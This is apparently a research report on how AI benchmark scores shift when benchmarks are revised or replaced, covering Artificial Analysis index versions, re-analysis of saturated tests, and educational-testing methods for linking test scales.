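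The January 2026 update, version 4.0, lowered the top score from 73 to 50, according to The Decoder's *New Artificial Analysis benchmark shows OpenAI, Anthropic, and Google locked*. Plotting both versions as one series would make the best models appear to have suddenly become much worse. A drop that large is easy to spot, but later changes had less obvious effects.

In August, Artificial Analysis (2026) released version 4.1.1, which replaced the AI models that mark answers on three tests and updated the tasks and marking of a fourth. The company re-scored all published results, so users could still compare models within the new version. Most scores changed by less than a point, but Meta's Muse Spark 1.2 gained 2.7 points, so changes in marking alone can be as large as the gaps between leading models.

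Two larger updates came in September. On the 4th, version 4.2 added two tests of office work and documents and removed GPQA Diamond, a set of graduate-level science questions, because it had saturated. Artificial Analysis (2026) said it had delayed updates to keep the index stable through several model launches, then brought them forward because frontier models were improving so quickly. Version 4.3 followed on the 7th, with Terminal-Bench 4.0 and a new test of workflows across business software.

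GPT-6 Astra appeared on 3 September, so it received scores just before and just after these changes. Willison (2026) quotes the company's first assessment, which gave Astra 61, the same as GPT-5.6 Sol and five points below Claude Fable 5.1. The table compares those scores, and Opus 5's from August, with the results on version 4.3.

| Model | Version 4.1.1 | Version 4.3 | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
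| Claude Fable 5.1 | 66 | 53 | −13 |
| Claude Opus 5 | 63 | 51 | −12 |
| GPT-6 Astra | 61 | 53 | −8 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 61 | 47 | −14 |

On 3 September, the index showed Astra level with Sol. By the 9th, Artificial Analysis (2026) showed Astra six points ahead of Sol. Astra had also overtaken Opus 5 and caught up with Fable 5.1, although none of these models had changed.

The table also shows that no formula can convert old scores to new ones using the old total alone. Astra and Sol both scored 61 on the old version but 53 and 47, respectively, on the new one. A conversion would need the scores on the separate tests, and new runs for any tests that are new to the index.

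Part of the shift comes from the index's weights. Terminal-Bench 4.0 counts for 10% of version 4.3, and Astra leads Sol on it by 19.2 points, which adds 1.9 points to Astra's lead on the index. On Terminal-Bench 2.1, where Sol scored 89%, Astra could have led by at most 11 points, or 1.1 on the index. GDP.pdf, one of the tests added in version 4.2, adds another half point to Astra's lead. A saturated test still counts toward every model's total but does little to separate the leaders, so replacing it can widen the gaps between them even if the new test favours no model.

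Some components also have scales that can change. AA-Briefcase, the largest part of version 4.3, ranks models by comparing their work in pairs, which produces ratings with no natural zero or maximum. Artificial Analysis currently fixes one reference model at 1,000, then subtracts 500 from each rating and divides by 2,000 to get a figure between 0 and 1. The company says it may change these reference values as models improve, so the index can shift again without any new tasks.

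### Version 5 and the separate scale for progress

Artificial Analysis launched version 5 of its index on 28 October 2026. Tests that were added or changed version at the launch made up 65% of the index's weight. By then, all ten tests in January's version 4.0 had been dropped or changed. IT之家 reported that the best model led the best open-weight model, one that anyone can download, by 3 points on version 4.3 and 12 on version 5. That comparison counts Kimi K3.1 Pro as open-weight, although its developer had not yet published the full weights.

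The company's version history lists the tests that it added, removed or reweighted, but gives no conversion from old scores to new ones. The company also did not re-score all its older models. Globaia reports that it switched its chart of the AI race from the index to Epoch's pooled scale because version 5 covered only the newest models, so the chart could no longer go back to 2023. Raschka, who maintains a gallery of model designs, found that some models had a score on version 4.3.2 but none on version 5, and keeps the versions separate.

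Artificial Analysis launched a second measure on the same day instead of converting the old scores. The Artificial Analysis Progress Index uses item response theory to place models released years apart on one scale. IT之家 says the method draws on Epoch's. Artificial Analysis' *AI Trends* now uses the Progress Index to chart progress over time and keeps the Intelligence Index for comparing current models. This split is reasonable because the best test of current models has to change often, while a record of progress needs continuity. Scores from different versions of the Intelligence Index therefore should not be read as a trend.

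The replacements continued after the launch. In November, Artificial Analysis adopted improved marking for CritPt, a physics test, in version 5.0.1 and regraded every model on the test.

### The successions side by side

These histories show what can go wrong with a benchmark, but not how often it does. People write about benchmarks that developers quote, that models beat unexpectedly fast or that turn out to contain faults. Most benchmarks attract far less attention, as Ott and colleagues' survey showed. Single histories also lack a comparison group. FrontierMath's short life can't show that hard tests generally saturate quickly, and two failed audits of programming tests can't give an error rate for other fields.

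Even within one benchmark's history, several things often changed at once, so their separate effects are hard to estimate. The table lists the main changes, and the last column gives anything the old and new versions share that could support a link.

| Succession | Items | Format | Scoring | Harness | Published overlap |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GLUE to SuperGLUE | Mostly new | More varied tasks | Average over tasks, as before | Teams train their own models, as before | Two tasks kept, one in a new form |
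| MMLU to MMLU-Pro | Part old, part new, after filtering | Up to ten options instead of four | Guessing earns about 10% instead of 25% | Prompts ask for step-by-step reasoning | Same models on both |
| SWE-bench to Verified | 500 of the original tasks | Same | Same kind of software tests | Differs between developers | All 500 tasks |
| Verified to SWE-bench Pro | New and harder | Similar | Same kind of software tests | Differs between developers | Some models on both |
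| FrontierMath Tier 4, original to corrected | 50 problems cut to 43, with corrections | Same | Corrected answers | Epoch runs both | Problems that needed no correction |
| Humanity's Last Exam to HLE-Diamond | 2,500 questions cut to 1,000, with updates | Similar | An AI model marks the answers | Artificial Analysis runs both | Questions kept from the original |
| ARC-AGI-1 to ARC-AGI-2 | New and harder | Same grids | Share of puzzles solved, as before | Differs between entries | Some models on both |
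| ARC-AGI-2 to ARC-AGI-3 | New | Interactive games | Efficiency compared with people | Two harnesses, 37 points apart for Astra | Some models on both, often near the floor of the new test |
| Terminal-Bench 2.1 to 4.0 | 89 tasks replaced by 66 harder ones | Same | Same kind of software tests | Terminus 2 replaced by mini-swe-agent | Some models on both |
| Intelligence Index 4.1.1 to 4.3 | Two tests replaced, two added, one removed | More office work | New weights | Changed for Terminal-Bench | Several models on both, with no conversion |
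| Intelligence Index 4.3 to 5 | 65% of the weight on tests added or upgraded at the launch | More science and coding tasks | New weights | Differs between tests | Newest models only, with no conversion and a separate scale for progress |

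## Re-analysis of saturated benchmarks: what information is left

Replacing a benchmark breaks the record of progress, so keeping an old test useful for longer would postpone the need for a new scale. When the top scores bunch together, researchers can weight the items differently, examine how models reached their correct answers, or measure something other than accuracy. All three methods can reveal differences that the scores don't show, but these may not be differences in what the test originally measured.

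### Weighting the items that models still fail

A raw score counts every item equally, while two-parameter IRT gives more weight to items with high discrimination. *Efficient Safety Benchmarking via Item Response Theory* (Spagliardi, Silva et al., 2026) applied two-parameter IRT to six safety benchmarks, on which a model passes an item by responding safely. On Anthropic Red Team, which has 1,000 items based on human-written hostile conversations, 67 of 77 models scored above 95%, but their estimated abilities still ranged from 1.19 to 6.06.

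The estimate is the value of θ that satisfies

θ = Σ aⱼ(xⱼ − Pⱼ(θ))

Here xⱼ is 1 if the model passes item j and 0 if it fails, aⱼ is the item's discrimination, and Pⱼ(θ) is the probability of passing. The θ on the left comes from assuming that abilities have a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1, which pulls every estimate toward 0.

If all models answer the same items, their ability estimates differ only through Σ aⱼxⱼ, the number of passes weighted by item discrimination. Suppose two models each fail 10 of 1,000 items. If the items the first model fails have an average discrimination of 1.5 and those the second fails average 0.5, the first loses 15 weighted points and the second loses 5. The second model therefore gets the higher ability estimate, although their raw scores are equal.

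Weighting items by their discrimination can improve a benchmark's scores. Strong models are no more likely than weak ones to pass an item with a wrong answer key, so such an item tends to have low discrimination and get little weight. However, near the ceiling there are few failures from which to estimate the weights. If only one or two of 77 models fail an item, those failures provide little evidence of how well it separates strong models from weak ones. The weights also depend on which models are in the sample, as Spagliardi and colleagues point out, so adding newer models can change them.

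The wide range of abilities that Anthropic Red Team reports exaggerates what weighting adds. In the team's example, models that score 95.7% and 99.9% can be nearly five units apart in ability. Converting those scores to logits, without weighting, already puts them 3.8 units apart. The scores also differ by 42 items out of 1,000, or more than six standard errors, so the raw scores were enough to separate the two models.

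The harder task is to rank models whose raw scores are almost tied. On every benchmark, the IRT ranking correlated at 0.97 or higher with the raw-score ranking, so weighting changed the overall order very little. Researchers could test whether the changes were improvements by checking which ranking better predicts results on another test. Spagliardi and colleagues did not do this because they consider the harms covered by different safety benchmarks too varied for such a check to make sense.

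Weighting items can't separate models that solve every item, because their results are identical. The software can still estimate their ability, but only because it assumes a spread of abilities. For 1,000 items with a discrimination of 1 and a difficulty of 0, and an assumed standard deviation of 1, a perfect score gives an ability of 5.25. Doubling the number of items raises the estimate to 5.83. Keeping 1,000 items but assuming a standard deviation of 2 raises it to 6.43.

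Some tests are already close to this point. *Lost in Benchmarks?* (2025), an IRT analysis of 11 benchmarks, found cases in which even the hardest questions were well below the ability of the best models. *MMGist* (2026) covers 23,250 items from 18 benchmarks that combine images and text. Twelve models averaged more than 90% on almost half of the items. There were 695 items that none of the models solved, but a manual check found that 27.8% of these were defective, which leaves fewer hard questions for later models.

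Removing faulty questions from a benchmark makes the remaining errors better evidence of model failure. *Do Large Language Model Benchmarks Test Reliability?* (2025) found that faulty questions caused most of the errors on most of the benchmarks it examined. On one, cleaning cut the average number of errors per model from 56.2 to 9.9. Almost every model still made some mistakes on almost every cleaned benchmark. An easy benchmark can therefore still measure how often models fail simple questions, but not how they handle harder ones.

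### Judging how models reach correct answers

Two models can solve the same problem with very different skill. In *Evaluating Model Capabilities After Benchmark Saturation* (2026), researchers from LASR Labs (an AI safety research programme), the UK AI Security Institute and other institutions tested whether transcripts, the records of a model's reasoning, messages and tool use during a task, reveal this difference.

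The team simulated saturation with past models. For each half-year, they used models from the previous half-year as references and counted an item as saturated if the three strongest references all answered it correctly. They estimated every model's ability from the remaining, harder items. They then tried to predict the abilities of eight newer models from up to 100 saturated items, using only transcripts that ended in a correct answer so that the predictions could not draw on differences in accuracy.

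The table compares the methods' errors on 16 models from late 2025 and early 2026, averaged over science, mathematics, coding and cybersecurity. The error is the mean squared difference between predicted and measured ability.

| Method | How it predicts ability | Error |
|---|---|---|
| Baseline | Gives every new model the average ability of the references | 1.37 |
| Text features | Uses length, number of tool calls and the frequency of certain kinds of words | 0.86 |
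| Embeddings | Turns each transcript into a list of numbers and fits a regression | 1.01 |
| Absolute scoring | An AI judge rates each transcript from 1 to 10 | 1.01 |
| Pairwise judging | An AI judge compares two correct transcripts and picks the more capable model | 0.26 |

Pairwise judging was the only method that clearly beat the baseline after the team allowed for the uncertainty of its predictions. To turn the judge's choices into abilities, they first had it compare the references with each other. These comparisons give k in

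logit(share of comparisons that A wins) = k(θ_A − θ_B)

For example, if a new model wins 75% of its comparisons with a reference, the logit is 1.1. If k is 0.55, the new model is two units above that reference. The final prediction combines such estimates across references and benchmarks, and pulls the result toward the references' average.

An error of 0.26 corresponds to a typical miss of about half a unit, which is small compared with the gap between some generations of models but large compared with the differences within one. The eight models from early 2026 span only 0.54 units in science on the team's overall ability scale, and the typical miss for that period was 0.50. In coding they span 1.05 units, and the typical miss was 0.33. Judging is therefore probably better at showing that a new generation is stronger than at ranking the models within it. The ranking could still be right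 if the judge underestimated all the models by a similar amount.

The method worked best in coding and cybersecurity, where models take many steps and use tools. In science and mathematics, the team could test it on ten combinations of subject and half-year, going back to early 2024. It did no better than the baseline in four of them, including mathematics in early 2026.

The judge did worst on the first reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before answering. In mathematics in early 2025, it placed five of these models 2.1 to 3.0 units too low. Its mean squared error was 6.20 for these five, against 0.24 for three ordinary models from the same period. Hiding the reasoning text reduced the error only to 3.37, so the extra text explains only part of it. This is a serious weakness for a record of progress, because the method missed an unusually large jump in ability.

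The judge can also reward the appearance of skill. In one physics example, it preferred a stronger model's longer derivation in both presentation orders and missed an error in it. Adding more transcripts does not remove this bias, and in mathematics in early 2026, adding them made the predictions worse.

Pairwise judging is also less accurate without access to the models' reasoning, which developers of closed models usually hide. Removing the reasoning from the transcripts raised the error in coding from 0.18 to 0.62. Even with reasoning hidden, pairwise judging beat the baseline in coding for all six closed models tested, including GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Opus 4.8. But beating the baseline does not require much precision, because it assumes that new models are no better than the average of the previous half-year.

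### What CORE-Bench can measure besides accuracy

CORE-Bench Hard gives an AI agent the code and data from a published paper and asks it to reproduce specific results. An agent is a model plus the harness that lets it run commands and edit files. In *Holistic Agent Leaderboard* (2025), GPT-5 at medium reasoning scored 26.7% on the 45 tasks with CORE-Agent, the harness from the benchmark's designers. Less than a year later the benchmark had saturated, and *Life After Benchmark Saturation* (Nadgir, Kapoor and colleagues, 2026) used it to study what a saturated benchmark can still measure.

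They first searched the agents' logs for faults. Fifteen tasks contained errors, such as wrong answers in the key or data that was no longer available, and 20 let agents find the answer without reproducing the paper. In one of those 20, an agent could guess the label of a blue line from the plotting software's default colour order. Four tasks had both problems, so 31 of the 45 were affected. Earlier agents had rarely exposed these faults because they often got stuck installing software.

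The team removed 16 tasks, edited 15 and added 10 to make a corrected version with 39 tasks. Only 14 of the original tasks stayed unchanged. That is very few for linking the versions, since each would count for about seven percentage points of the score on those 14 tasks.

The corrected version was saturated from the start. The best agent solved all 39 tasks and several others solved 38. GPT-5 at the medium setting now scored 84.6% with OpenAI's Codex CLI harness. Its rise from 26.7% therefore came from a new harness and corrected tasks, without any change of model. Nadgir and colleagues then looked for differences that accuracy did not show:

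| Measure | Test | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Performance in other fields | 12 agents on 19 tasks, mostly in engineering and physics | The top five scored 89.5% to 100%, too close to separate |
| Consistency | Five agents, with five further runs each | The most accurate agent was also the most consistent |
| Stated confidence | The same runs | Agents passed 93% of the time but gave an average confidence of 32% |
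| Cost | Tokens and dollars for 20 agents | GPT-5.3-Codex cost about 60% less than a GPT-5.4 agent with the same score |
| Effect of the harness | Three models, each with three harnesses | GPT-5.4 at the medium setting scored 94.9% with Codex CLI and 51.3% with CORE-Agent |
| Help to people | Five researchers reproducing results from 20 papers | Work without an agent took 2.1 times as long |

The results in other fields suggest that the agents had not simply adapted to the original tasks, although 19 tasks is a small sample. They also show that new tasks of the same kind and difficulty would not have made the test able to distinguish between agents again.

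Cost is the measure that most clearly separates agents with equal accuracy. Consistency adds less than it appears to, because high accuracy leaves little room for inconsistency. An agent that passes 97% of its runs can get different results in at most about 6% of pairs of runs on the same task, compared with about 26% for an agent that passes 85%. Stated confidence has plenty of room for improvement, but no agent's confidence distinguished its right answers from its wrong ones better than chance.

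The harness results help interpret scores, but they do not rank the models. CORE-Agent limited GPT-5.4 to 51.3%, yet Claude Opus 4.6 scored 100% with it. Equal scores can also hide different abilities. Claude Opus 4.5 scored 82.1% with both CORE-Agent and another harness, OpenCode, but the results differed on 12 of the 39 tasks.

The study of whether an agent helps people addresses a question that matters more to many users than benchmark accuracy. The team tested only one agent, so the results cannot be used to compare models. The participants also co-wrote the paper, and they had no independently verified answers to check the results against.

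### Whether the old series continues

A record of progress has to measure the same quantity throughout, so a chart of accuracy cannot switch to cost or consistency once accuracy reaches, say, 97%. Dollar costs also change with developers' prices, so a price cut would look like technical progress.

Rerunning the older models would not fully solve this. If an analyst plotted the cost of reaching 95% accuracy, for example, an agent that never reaches 95% would have no value to plot. Most older models would be missing, and the two parts of the record would overlap only for models near the ceiling.

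Nadgir and colleagues argue that accuracy alone was always an incomplete measure, and that people who deploy agents also need to know about cost, reliability and usefulness. They accept that replacing a saturated test may suit developers who want to compare accuracy, and they do not claim to extend the accuracy series. Their argument is a good reason to keep running old benchmarks, but it does not solve the problem of linking old scores to new ones.

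Transcript judging is a more credible way to extend the old series, because researchers can check its predictions against the number of harder items that models solve. The judge may be responding to style or effort, but that does not matter as long as its choices predict ability accurately. The failure with reasoning models shows that the relationship between the judge's choices and ability can change suddenly, and the LASR Labs team acknowledge that their methods are not yet robust to such changes.

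The method also depends on an existing scale, because the references need known abilities. In this study, those abilities came from items that not all of the strongest references had solved. If a benchmark has no such items left, researchers need another test to establish the abilities, and they need to recalibrate as models change. At best, judging transcripts could serve as a stopgap for the months until a harder test is ready.

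## What educational testing knows about linking two tests

When a harder test is ready, researchers need a way to relate its scores to those on the old one. Testing organisations have worked on this problem for about a century. During the First World War the US Army divided questions at random among several forms of its intelligence test to prevent cheating. Moses recounts that when forms proved about equally hard, the Army treated their scores as interchangeable. The SAT, a US college admissions test, first linked its forms through shared questions in 1941.

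Mislevy (1992), in *Linking Educational Assessments*, warned that statistics cannot make all tests comparable. How far analysts can trust a link depends on how alike the tests are, who took them, and what has changed since.

### From equating to prediction

The table lists the kinds of link from strongest to weakest. It combines the scheme in the National Research Council's *Uncommon Measures* (1999) with one by the statisticians Paul Holland and Neil Dorans, which Moses follows.

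| Link | The two tests | What the link allows | Example |
|---|---|---|---|
| Equating | Forms of one test, with the same blueprint and about the same difficulty and reliability | Using either score in place of the other | Successive forms of the SAT |
| Calibration | Same subject matter, but different length, precision or level | One scale, with different margins of error | A short screening test and the full version |
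| Concordance | Similar content and uses, but different specifications | A table of matching scores for a particular group | The SAT and the ACT, a rival admissions test |
| Prediction, or projection | Any two related tests that the same people have taken | A best guess at one score from the other, in one direction only | School mathematics results of US military applicants, estimated from their aptitude test |
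| Moderation | Different tests taken by different groups | Very general comparisons | National and international school assessments |

Researchers also use "calibration" for fitting an IRT model to a set of items, and Moses avoids the term because of such ambiguities.

MMLU-Pro kept part of MMLU's questions and tests similar knowledge at a higher level, so calibration is a reasonable aim. The games in ARC-AGI-3 differ so much from the original ARC-AGI puzzles that prediction is probably the most an analyst could hope for. Better statistics can't move a pair of tests to a stronger type of link in the table, because the type of link possible depends on the tests themselves.

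Concordance and prediction can both use a straight line, but the lines have different slopes. If x is a score on the old test and y a score on the new one, they are

Concordance: y = μ_Y + (σ_Y/σ_X)(x − μ_X)

Prediction: y = μ_Y + ρ(σ_Y/σ_X)(x − μ_X)

Here μ is a test's mean score, σ is its standard deviation, and ρ is the correlation between the two tests. Concordance gives the two sets of scores the same mean and spread. Prediction minimises the error in guessing y by pulling the guess toward the average, because part of any high score comes from luck or from skills that the other test does not measure.

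If scores on the old and new tests have a correlation of 0.8, a model two standard deviations above average on the old test has a predicted score 1.6 standard deviations above average on the new one. Predicting the old score from 1.6 gives 1.28, not 2. A chart that chained such predictions across several benchmarks would make the best models seem to move closer to the average each time a benchmark was replaced, even if the models had not changed.

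Dorans recommends a concordance only when the correlation between the two tests' scores is at least 0.866, the point at which knowing the old score halves the typical error in predicting the new one. That error is √(1 − ρ²) times the standard deviation of the new scores, where ρ is the correlation. When Virginia switched school tests in 1997, a sample of 596 pupils took both, and their mathematics scores correlated at 0.81, which cuts the error by only 41%.

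Correlations between AI benchmarks can look better than this because models differ so much in ability. Suppose two benchmarks correlate at 0.95 across models whose abilities have a standard deviation of 2 logits. Among leading models with a standard deviation of 0.5 logits, the same relationship gives a correlation of about 0.61. The link could therefore be fairly accurate for comparing generations of models but a poor guide to the order of the leading ones.

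### The conditions for equating

Holland and Dorans list six conditions for equating. No real pair of tests meets them perfectly, and Moses treats them as goals for test designers. The conditions are useful for AI benchmarks mainly because failure to meet each one indicates a different kind of error in the link.

| Condition | What it requires | A harder successor benchmark |
|---|---|---|
| Same construct | Both tests measure the same knowledge or skill | Often fails, because designers add new kinds of task |
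| Same conditions | Instructions, timing, aids and marking match | Holds only if evaluators keep the harness and budget fixed |
| Equal and high reliability | Both tests measure with the same small error | Fails for models near the ceiling of the old test or the floor of the new one |
| Indifference, or equity | Test takers of any given ability have no reason to prefer one test | Fails where the tests differ in reliability |
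| Same link in every population | Any group of test takers gives the same conversion | Doubtful if developers train for particular tests |
| Symmetry | Converting a score to the other scale and back returns the original | Holds if analysts align the scales instead of predicting |

Two tests can have identical average scores and still not be interchangeable, because candidates may not be indifferent between them if one is less reliable. The National Research Council repeats an old piece of testing lore that a candidate who expects to do badly should choose the less reliable test, because it offers a better chance of a lucky score. For example, a candidate whose true ability is one logit below the pass mark will pass about 2% of the time if the test has a standard error of half a logit, and about 16% of the time if the standard error is one logit.

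A saturated benchmark measures the leading models much less precisely than its successor does, so a developer with a slightly weaker model would do better to quote the old benchmark. Converting both scores to one scale does not remove this difference in precision.

The SAT and ACT show why a link can depend on who takes the tests. Mathematics made up half of one SAT total but a quarter of the ACT total, so two groups with the same average ACT score could have different average SAT scores if one was stronger in mathematics. The conversion did differ between men and women and between ethnic groups. For AI models, the equivalent groups might be models from different developers. If one company concentrates on coding and another on general knowledge, a link estimated from the first company's models could be wrong for the second's, even with thousands of items on each test.

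### Who takes which test

Linking two tests requires data that separate the difficulty of the tests from the ability of the people who took them. Educational testing has three main designs for collecting such data.

In a single-group design, the same people take both tests, so any difference in their scores must come from the tests or from chance, fatigue or practice. Testers can check for the effects of fatigue and practice by giving half of the group the tests in the opposite order.

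An equivalent-groups design divides people at random and gives each half a different test. This avoids fatigue and practice effects, but it needs a larger sample because the two halves will differ slightly by chance.

When different groups take the two tests at different times, testers include some of the same items, called anchor items, in both. Suppose last year's pupils averaged 70% on the old test and 50% on the anchors, and this year's averaged 60% on the new test and 65% on the anchors. If we treat each group as a single test taker and give every item a discrimination of 1, this year's pupils are 0.62 logits stronger, judging by the anchors. Yet their score on the new test is 0.44 logits below last year's score on the old one, so the new test is 1.06 logits harder, the sum of the two differences.

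The anchors should be a miniature version of the whole test and appear in similar positions in both tests. The usual advice is to have at least 20 anchors or at least 20% of the test. Anchors taken only from the easy questions in an AI benchmark would not represent the whole benchmark, and strong models would solve nearly all of them.

Analysts can link the old test to the anchors and then the anchors to the new test, which is called chaining, or they can use the anchor scores to estimate how one combined population would have done on both tests. Moses reports that chaining has less bias when the groups differ a lot in ability, while the second method has less random error when the groups are similar. Generations of AI models differ a lot in ability, which favours chaining.

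### Matching scores, items and curves

The straight-line method above matches only the means and standard deviations. Equipercentile linking matches the whole distribution of scores:

e(x) = G⁻¹(F(x))

Equipercentile linking matches scores that the same share of test takers score at or below. If 84% of a group score 70 or less on the old test and 84% score 45 or less on the new one, then 70 corresponds to 45. The method can follow a curved relationship between the tests, but it needs many test takers, and even then analysts usually smooth the distributions to reduce noise. It also matches the highest score on one test to the highest score on the other, so it would treat a perfect score on a saturated benchmark as equal to a perfect score on its much harder successor.

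IRT links the items or the abilities instead of the total scores. Because the zero and unit of an IRT scale are arbitrary, abilities from two separate analyses differ by an unknown shift B and stretch A:

θ_old = Aθ_new + B

The same change turns a difficulty b into Ab + B and a discrimination a into a/A, which leaves every predicted probability unchanged. The analyst has to find A and B.

In the mean-sigma method, A is the standard deviation of the anchors' difficulties in the old analysis divided by their standard deviation in the new one. B is the shift that then makes the means equal. If three anchors have difficulties of −1, 0 and 1 in the new analysis and 0.5, 1.7 and 2.9 in the old, A is 1.2 and B is 1.7. A model with an ability of 1.5 in the new analysis has an ability of 1.2 × 1.5 + 1.7 = 3.5 on the old scale.

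This method ignores the discriminations, and a single badly estimated difficulty can distort the spread. Characteristic-curve methods use both difficulties and discriminations. They plot each anchor item's expected score against ability, once from the old analysis and once from the new one, and choose the A and B that bring the curves closest together. Haebara's 1980 version adds up the differences item by item. Stocking and Lord's 1983 version first adds the anchors' curves into a single curve, so an anchor that has become easier can cancel out one that has become harder.

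Shared test takers can also serve as anchors. Li, Tang and colleagues (2026), in *Adaptive Testing for LLM Evaluation*, divided the items of several older benchmarks into subsets of at least 100, fitted each subset separately, and linked the subsets within each benchmark with the mean-sigma method. The anchors were more than 3,000 language models, all of which had answered every item. This worked under favourable conditions, because the linked subsets came from the same benchmark and the links did not have to span a large gap in difficulty.

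### A link on three common models

The linear method also works on logits, which makes it suitable for benchmarks that publish only total scores. In this invented example, evaluators have run three models on both tests.

| Common model | Old test | Old logit | New test | New logit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 60% | 0.41 | 20% | −1.39 |
| B | 75% | 1.10 | 35% | −0.62 |
| C | 90% | 2.20 | 60% | 0.41 |
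| Mean | | 1.234 | | −0.533 |
| Standard deviation | | 0.904 | | 0.899 |

The slope is 0.899/0.904, or about 0.99, and matching the means gives the rest:

new logit = 0.99 × old logit − 1.76

If each benchmark follows its own S-curve, the slope is the ratio of their discriminations. A slope near 1 means that a unit of ability has almost the same effect on both benchmarks. The 1.76 is then roughly the difference in their difficulty, which could not be calculated from two unconnected scores.

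A later model, D, scores 80% on the new test, which is a logit of 1.39. Solving the equation for the old logit gives 3.16, which corresponds to a score of about 96% on the old test.

The old test would have measured D poorly. With 500 items, its standard error at 96% is 0.23 logits, about two and a half times the error at 50%. If more than 4% of its items are faulty, D could not reach 96%. The converted score places D on the old scale but does not predict the result D would get on the old test.

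The conversion also depends on the line staying straight past model C, because no model that took both tests scored above 90% on the old one or 60% on the new one. A link on raw percentages fails sooner, since it would give D an old score of 106%.

### Linking error and how it builds up

If each test has 500 items, random variation in which items the three models solve gives the link a standard error of 0.09 logits at the middle of the models' range, a score of 37% on the new test. At D's score of 80%, the standard error rises to 0.28 logits. The 95% interval for D's equivalent score on the old test therefore runs from about 93% to 98%, not counting the error in D's own score.

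The choice of common models could matter more. If C were a little less suited to the new test and scored 50% instead of 60%, the slope would fall to 0.77 and D's equivalent would rise to 98%. This change in one model's result would move D up by about three-quarters of a logit. The standard formulas in educational testing estimate this kind of uncertainty from how much the link would vary across random samples of test takers. Three models that happened to be available to an evaluator are not a random sample, so the formulas give at best a rough guide.

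Errors accumulate when analysts link a third test to the second and a fourth to the third. If the errors are independent and each link has a standard error of 0.3 logits, a chain of four links has a standard error of 0.6 logits and a 95% interval of about plus or minus 1.2 logits. Errors in the same direction accumulate faster, so a bias of 0.2 logits at every link becomes 0.8 logits after four links.

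The best protection is to link each new test to several old ones. From 1994 to 2016, the SAT linked each new form to four earlier forms. This made odd results easier to spot and reduced the dependence on any single link. Test makers can also give an old form again and check whether it still produces the same scaled scores. An AI evaluator could do both cheaply by keeping a few retired benchmarks running, although a saturated benchmark adds little information about the newest models.

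### When the anchors or the teaching change

An anchor item only works if its difficulty stays the same. Suppose this year's models would solve 10 of 20 anchors without having seen them, but four anchors have leaked into their training data, and the models now solve all four instead of two. Their anchor score rises from 50% to 60%, or 0.41 logits. The analyst mistakes the rise for greater ability and concludes that the new test is 0.41 logits harder than it is. Every score on the new test then converts to an ability that is 0.41 logits too high, including the scores of models that never saw the leaked items.

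Testing organisations look for such items before finishing the link. Jewsbury, Nydick and colleagues (2026), in *Bayesian Consensus Calibration of Continuously Evolving IRT Item Banks*, describe the procedure for the Duolingo English Test, whose items change continually. They first fit a provisional mean-sigma link, remove the 10% of anchors furthest from it, and refit, up to five times. The final characteristic-curve link gives less weight to any anchors that still deviate. They also repeat the link for 200 plausible sets of item estimates, so that the linking error carries through to the final scale. After they linked four quarters of data, the item difficulties correlated at 0.998 with those from a single analysis of all the data.

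Screening works when only a minority of anchors drift. If most of an old benchmark has leaked, the leaked items drift together, and the intact ones look like the outliers. Duolingo also has hundreds of thousands of test takers each quarter, far more than the number of models in any AI comparison.

Whole tests can drift in the same way. The National Research Council describes links between state school tests and the National Assessment of Educational Progress (NAEP), a US survey of pupils that has no consequences for schools. In Kentucky and North Carolina, scores improved somewhat more on the state tests than on NAEP. As teaching came to match the state test more closely, the test became easier in effect, so an old conversion table overestimated how well later pupils would do on NAEP. When developers train models for a popular benchmark, any link that uses it can become inaccurate for the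 same reason.

A good link can also go out of date before anyone uses it. In the early 1970s the US government paid $1 million for the Anchor Test Study, which linked eight reading tests. The study used about 200,000 pupils to set national norms and 21 groups of about 5,000 pupils to link the tests. The tests proved similar enough to link with reasonable accuracy, but their publishers had changed them by the time the results came out. AI benchmarks change faster, so a link between versions needs a date and the exact version numbers.

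In some of the other studies the National Research Council reviewed, links worked better for averages than for individuals. A link in North Carolina predicted statewide NAEP results with only modest error. In a four-state study, the 95% interval for an individual pupil's converted score was almost two standard deviations wide. The Anchor Test Study's scale, by contrast, was accurate for individual pupils, but combining their results for a school or district increased the error. Analysts therefore need to check that a link is accurate for their intended use, which for AI is usually placing a single model on the scale.

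### Tests for different levels

Schools need to measure pupils' progress over several years, but a test for ten-year-olds is too easy to be useful for fifteen-year-olds. Vertical scaling puts tests for successive ages on one scale. It is the closest parallel in education to linking a series of increasingly hard AI benchmarks, but its results are much less certain than those of equating.

One way to link tests for different school years is to give pupils in neighbouring years some items in common and chain the links upward. Another is to give all pupils an extra test with items from every level. The two designs can give different estimates of growth, because the first measures progress on what neighbouring years study and the second measures progress across the whole subject. If schools teach division in years 3 and 4, for example, pupils in those years improve quickly on division items while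 older pupils improve very little, so measured growth depends on the choice of items.

The unit of the scale can also change. In several vertical scales from the 1980s, the spread of scores shrank from one year to the next, most often in scales that used IRT. This made weaker pupils seem to catch up with stronger ones, although methods without IRT gave different results. Specialists suspected early estimation methods, changes in what the tests measured, and unequal units along the scale, but never established the cause. Wendy Yen, a specialist in these scales, compared them to a folding ruler and a ruler that bends. Later scales have generally not shrunk this way, but their results still depend on the IRT model and on whether analysts fit all the levels together or separately.

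Bending is especially serious for claims about the speed of AI progress. If every link shrinks gains by 10%, a real gain of one logit on the fourth test in a series appears as 0.73 logits on the scale of the first. Steady progress would then look like a slowdown, or like acceleration if the error ran the other way. Neither error would change the order of the models, so the ranking would not reveal it.

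### The NAEP reading anomaly

NAEP reading scores fell sharply between 1984 and 1986 among 9- and 17-year-olds but rose slightly among 13-year-olds. *Drop in Scores On Reading Test Baffles Experts* (Rothman, 1988) reported that these were apparently the first such abnormal results in NAEP's 18 years, and that investigating them had delayed their publication by at least four months.

Beaton, Ferris and colleagues (1988), in *The NAEP 1985-86 Reading Anomaly*, ruled out mistakes in sampling, scaling and quality control. They could not rule out the changes NAEP had made to parts of the assessment, or estimate the effect of those changes from the existing data. According to Rothman (1988), in *NAEP's 'Anomaly' Blamed on Changes In Test's Design*, most of an expert panel blamed the changes and suggested that they had hurt weaker pupils in particular. One member, Jeanne Chall of Harvard, argued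 that the declines were real.

The question was settled only after NAEP tested pupils again in 1988 and Zwick, Beaton and colleagues (1990) analysed the results in *The Effect of Changes in the National Assessment*. *'Anomaly' in 1986 Reading Results Is Reconfirmed* (Rothman, 1990) reported that reading had declined only slightly between 1984 and 1986 and was back at its 1984 level by 1988. Most of the apparent fall probably came from asking the 1984 questions in a different context. Zwick (1992) also points to changes in the order of the items. The National Research Council notes that no single change was large enough to explain the fall, but that many very small effects added up.

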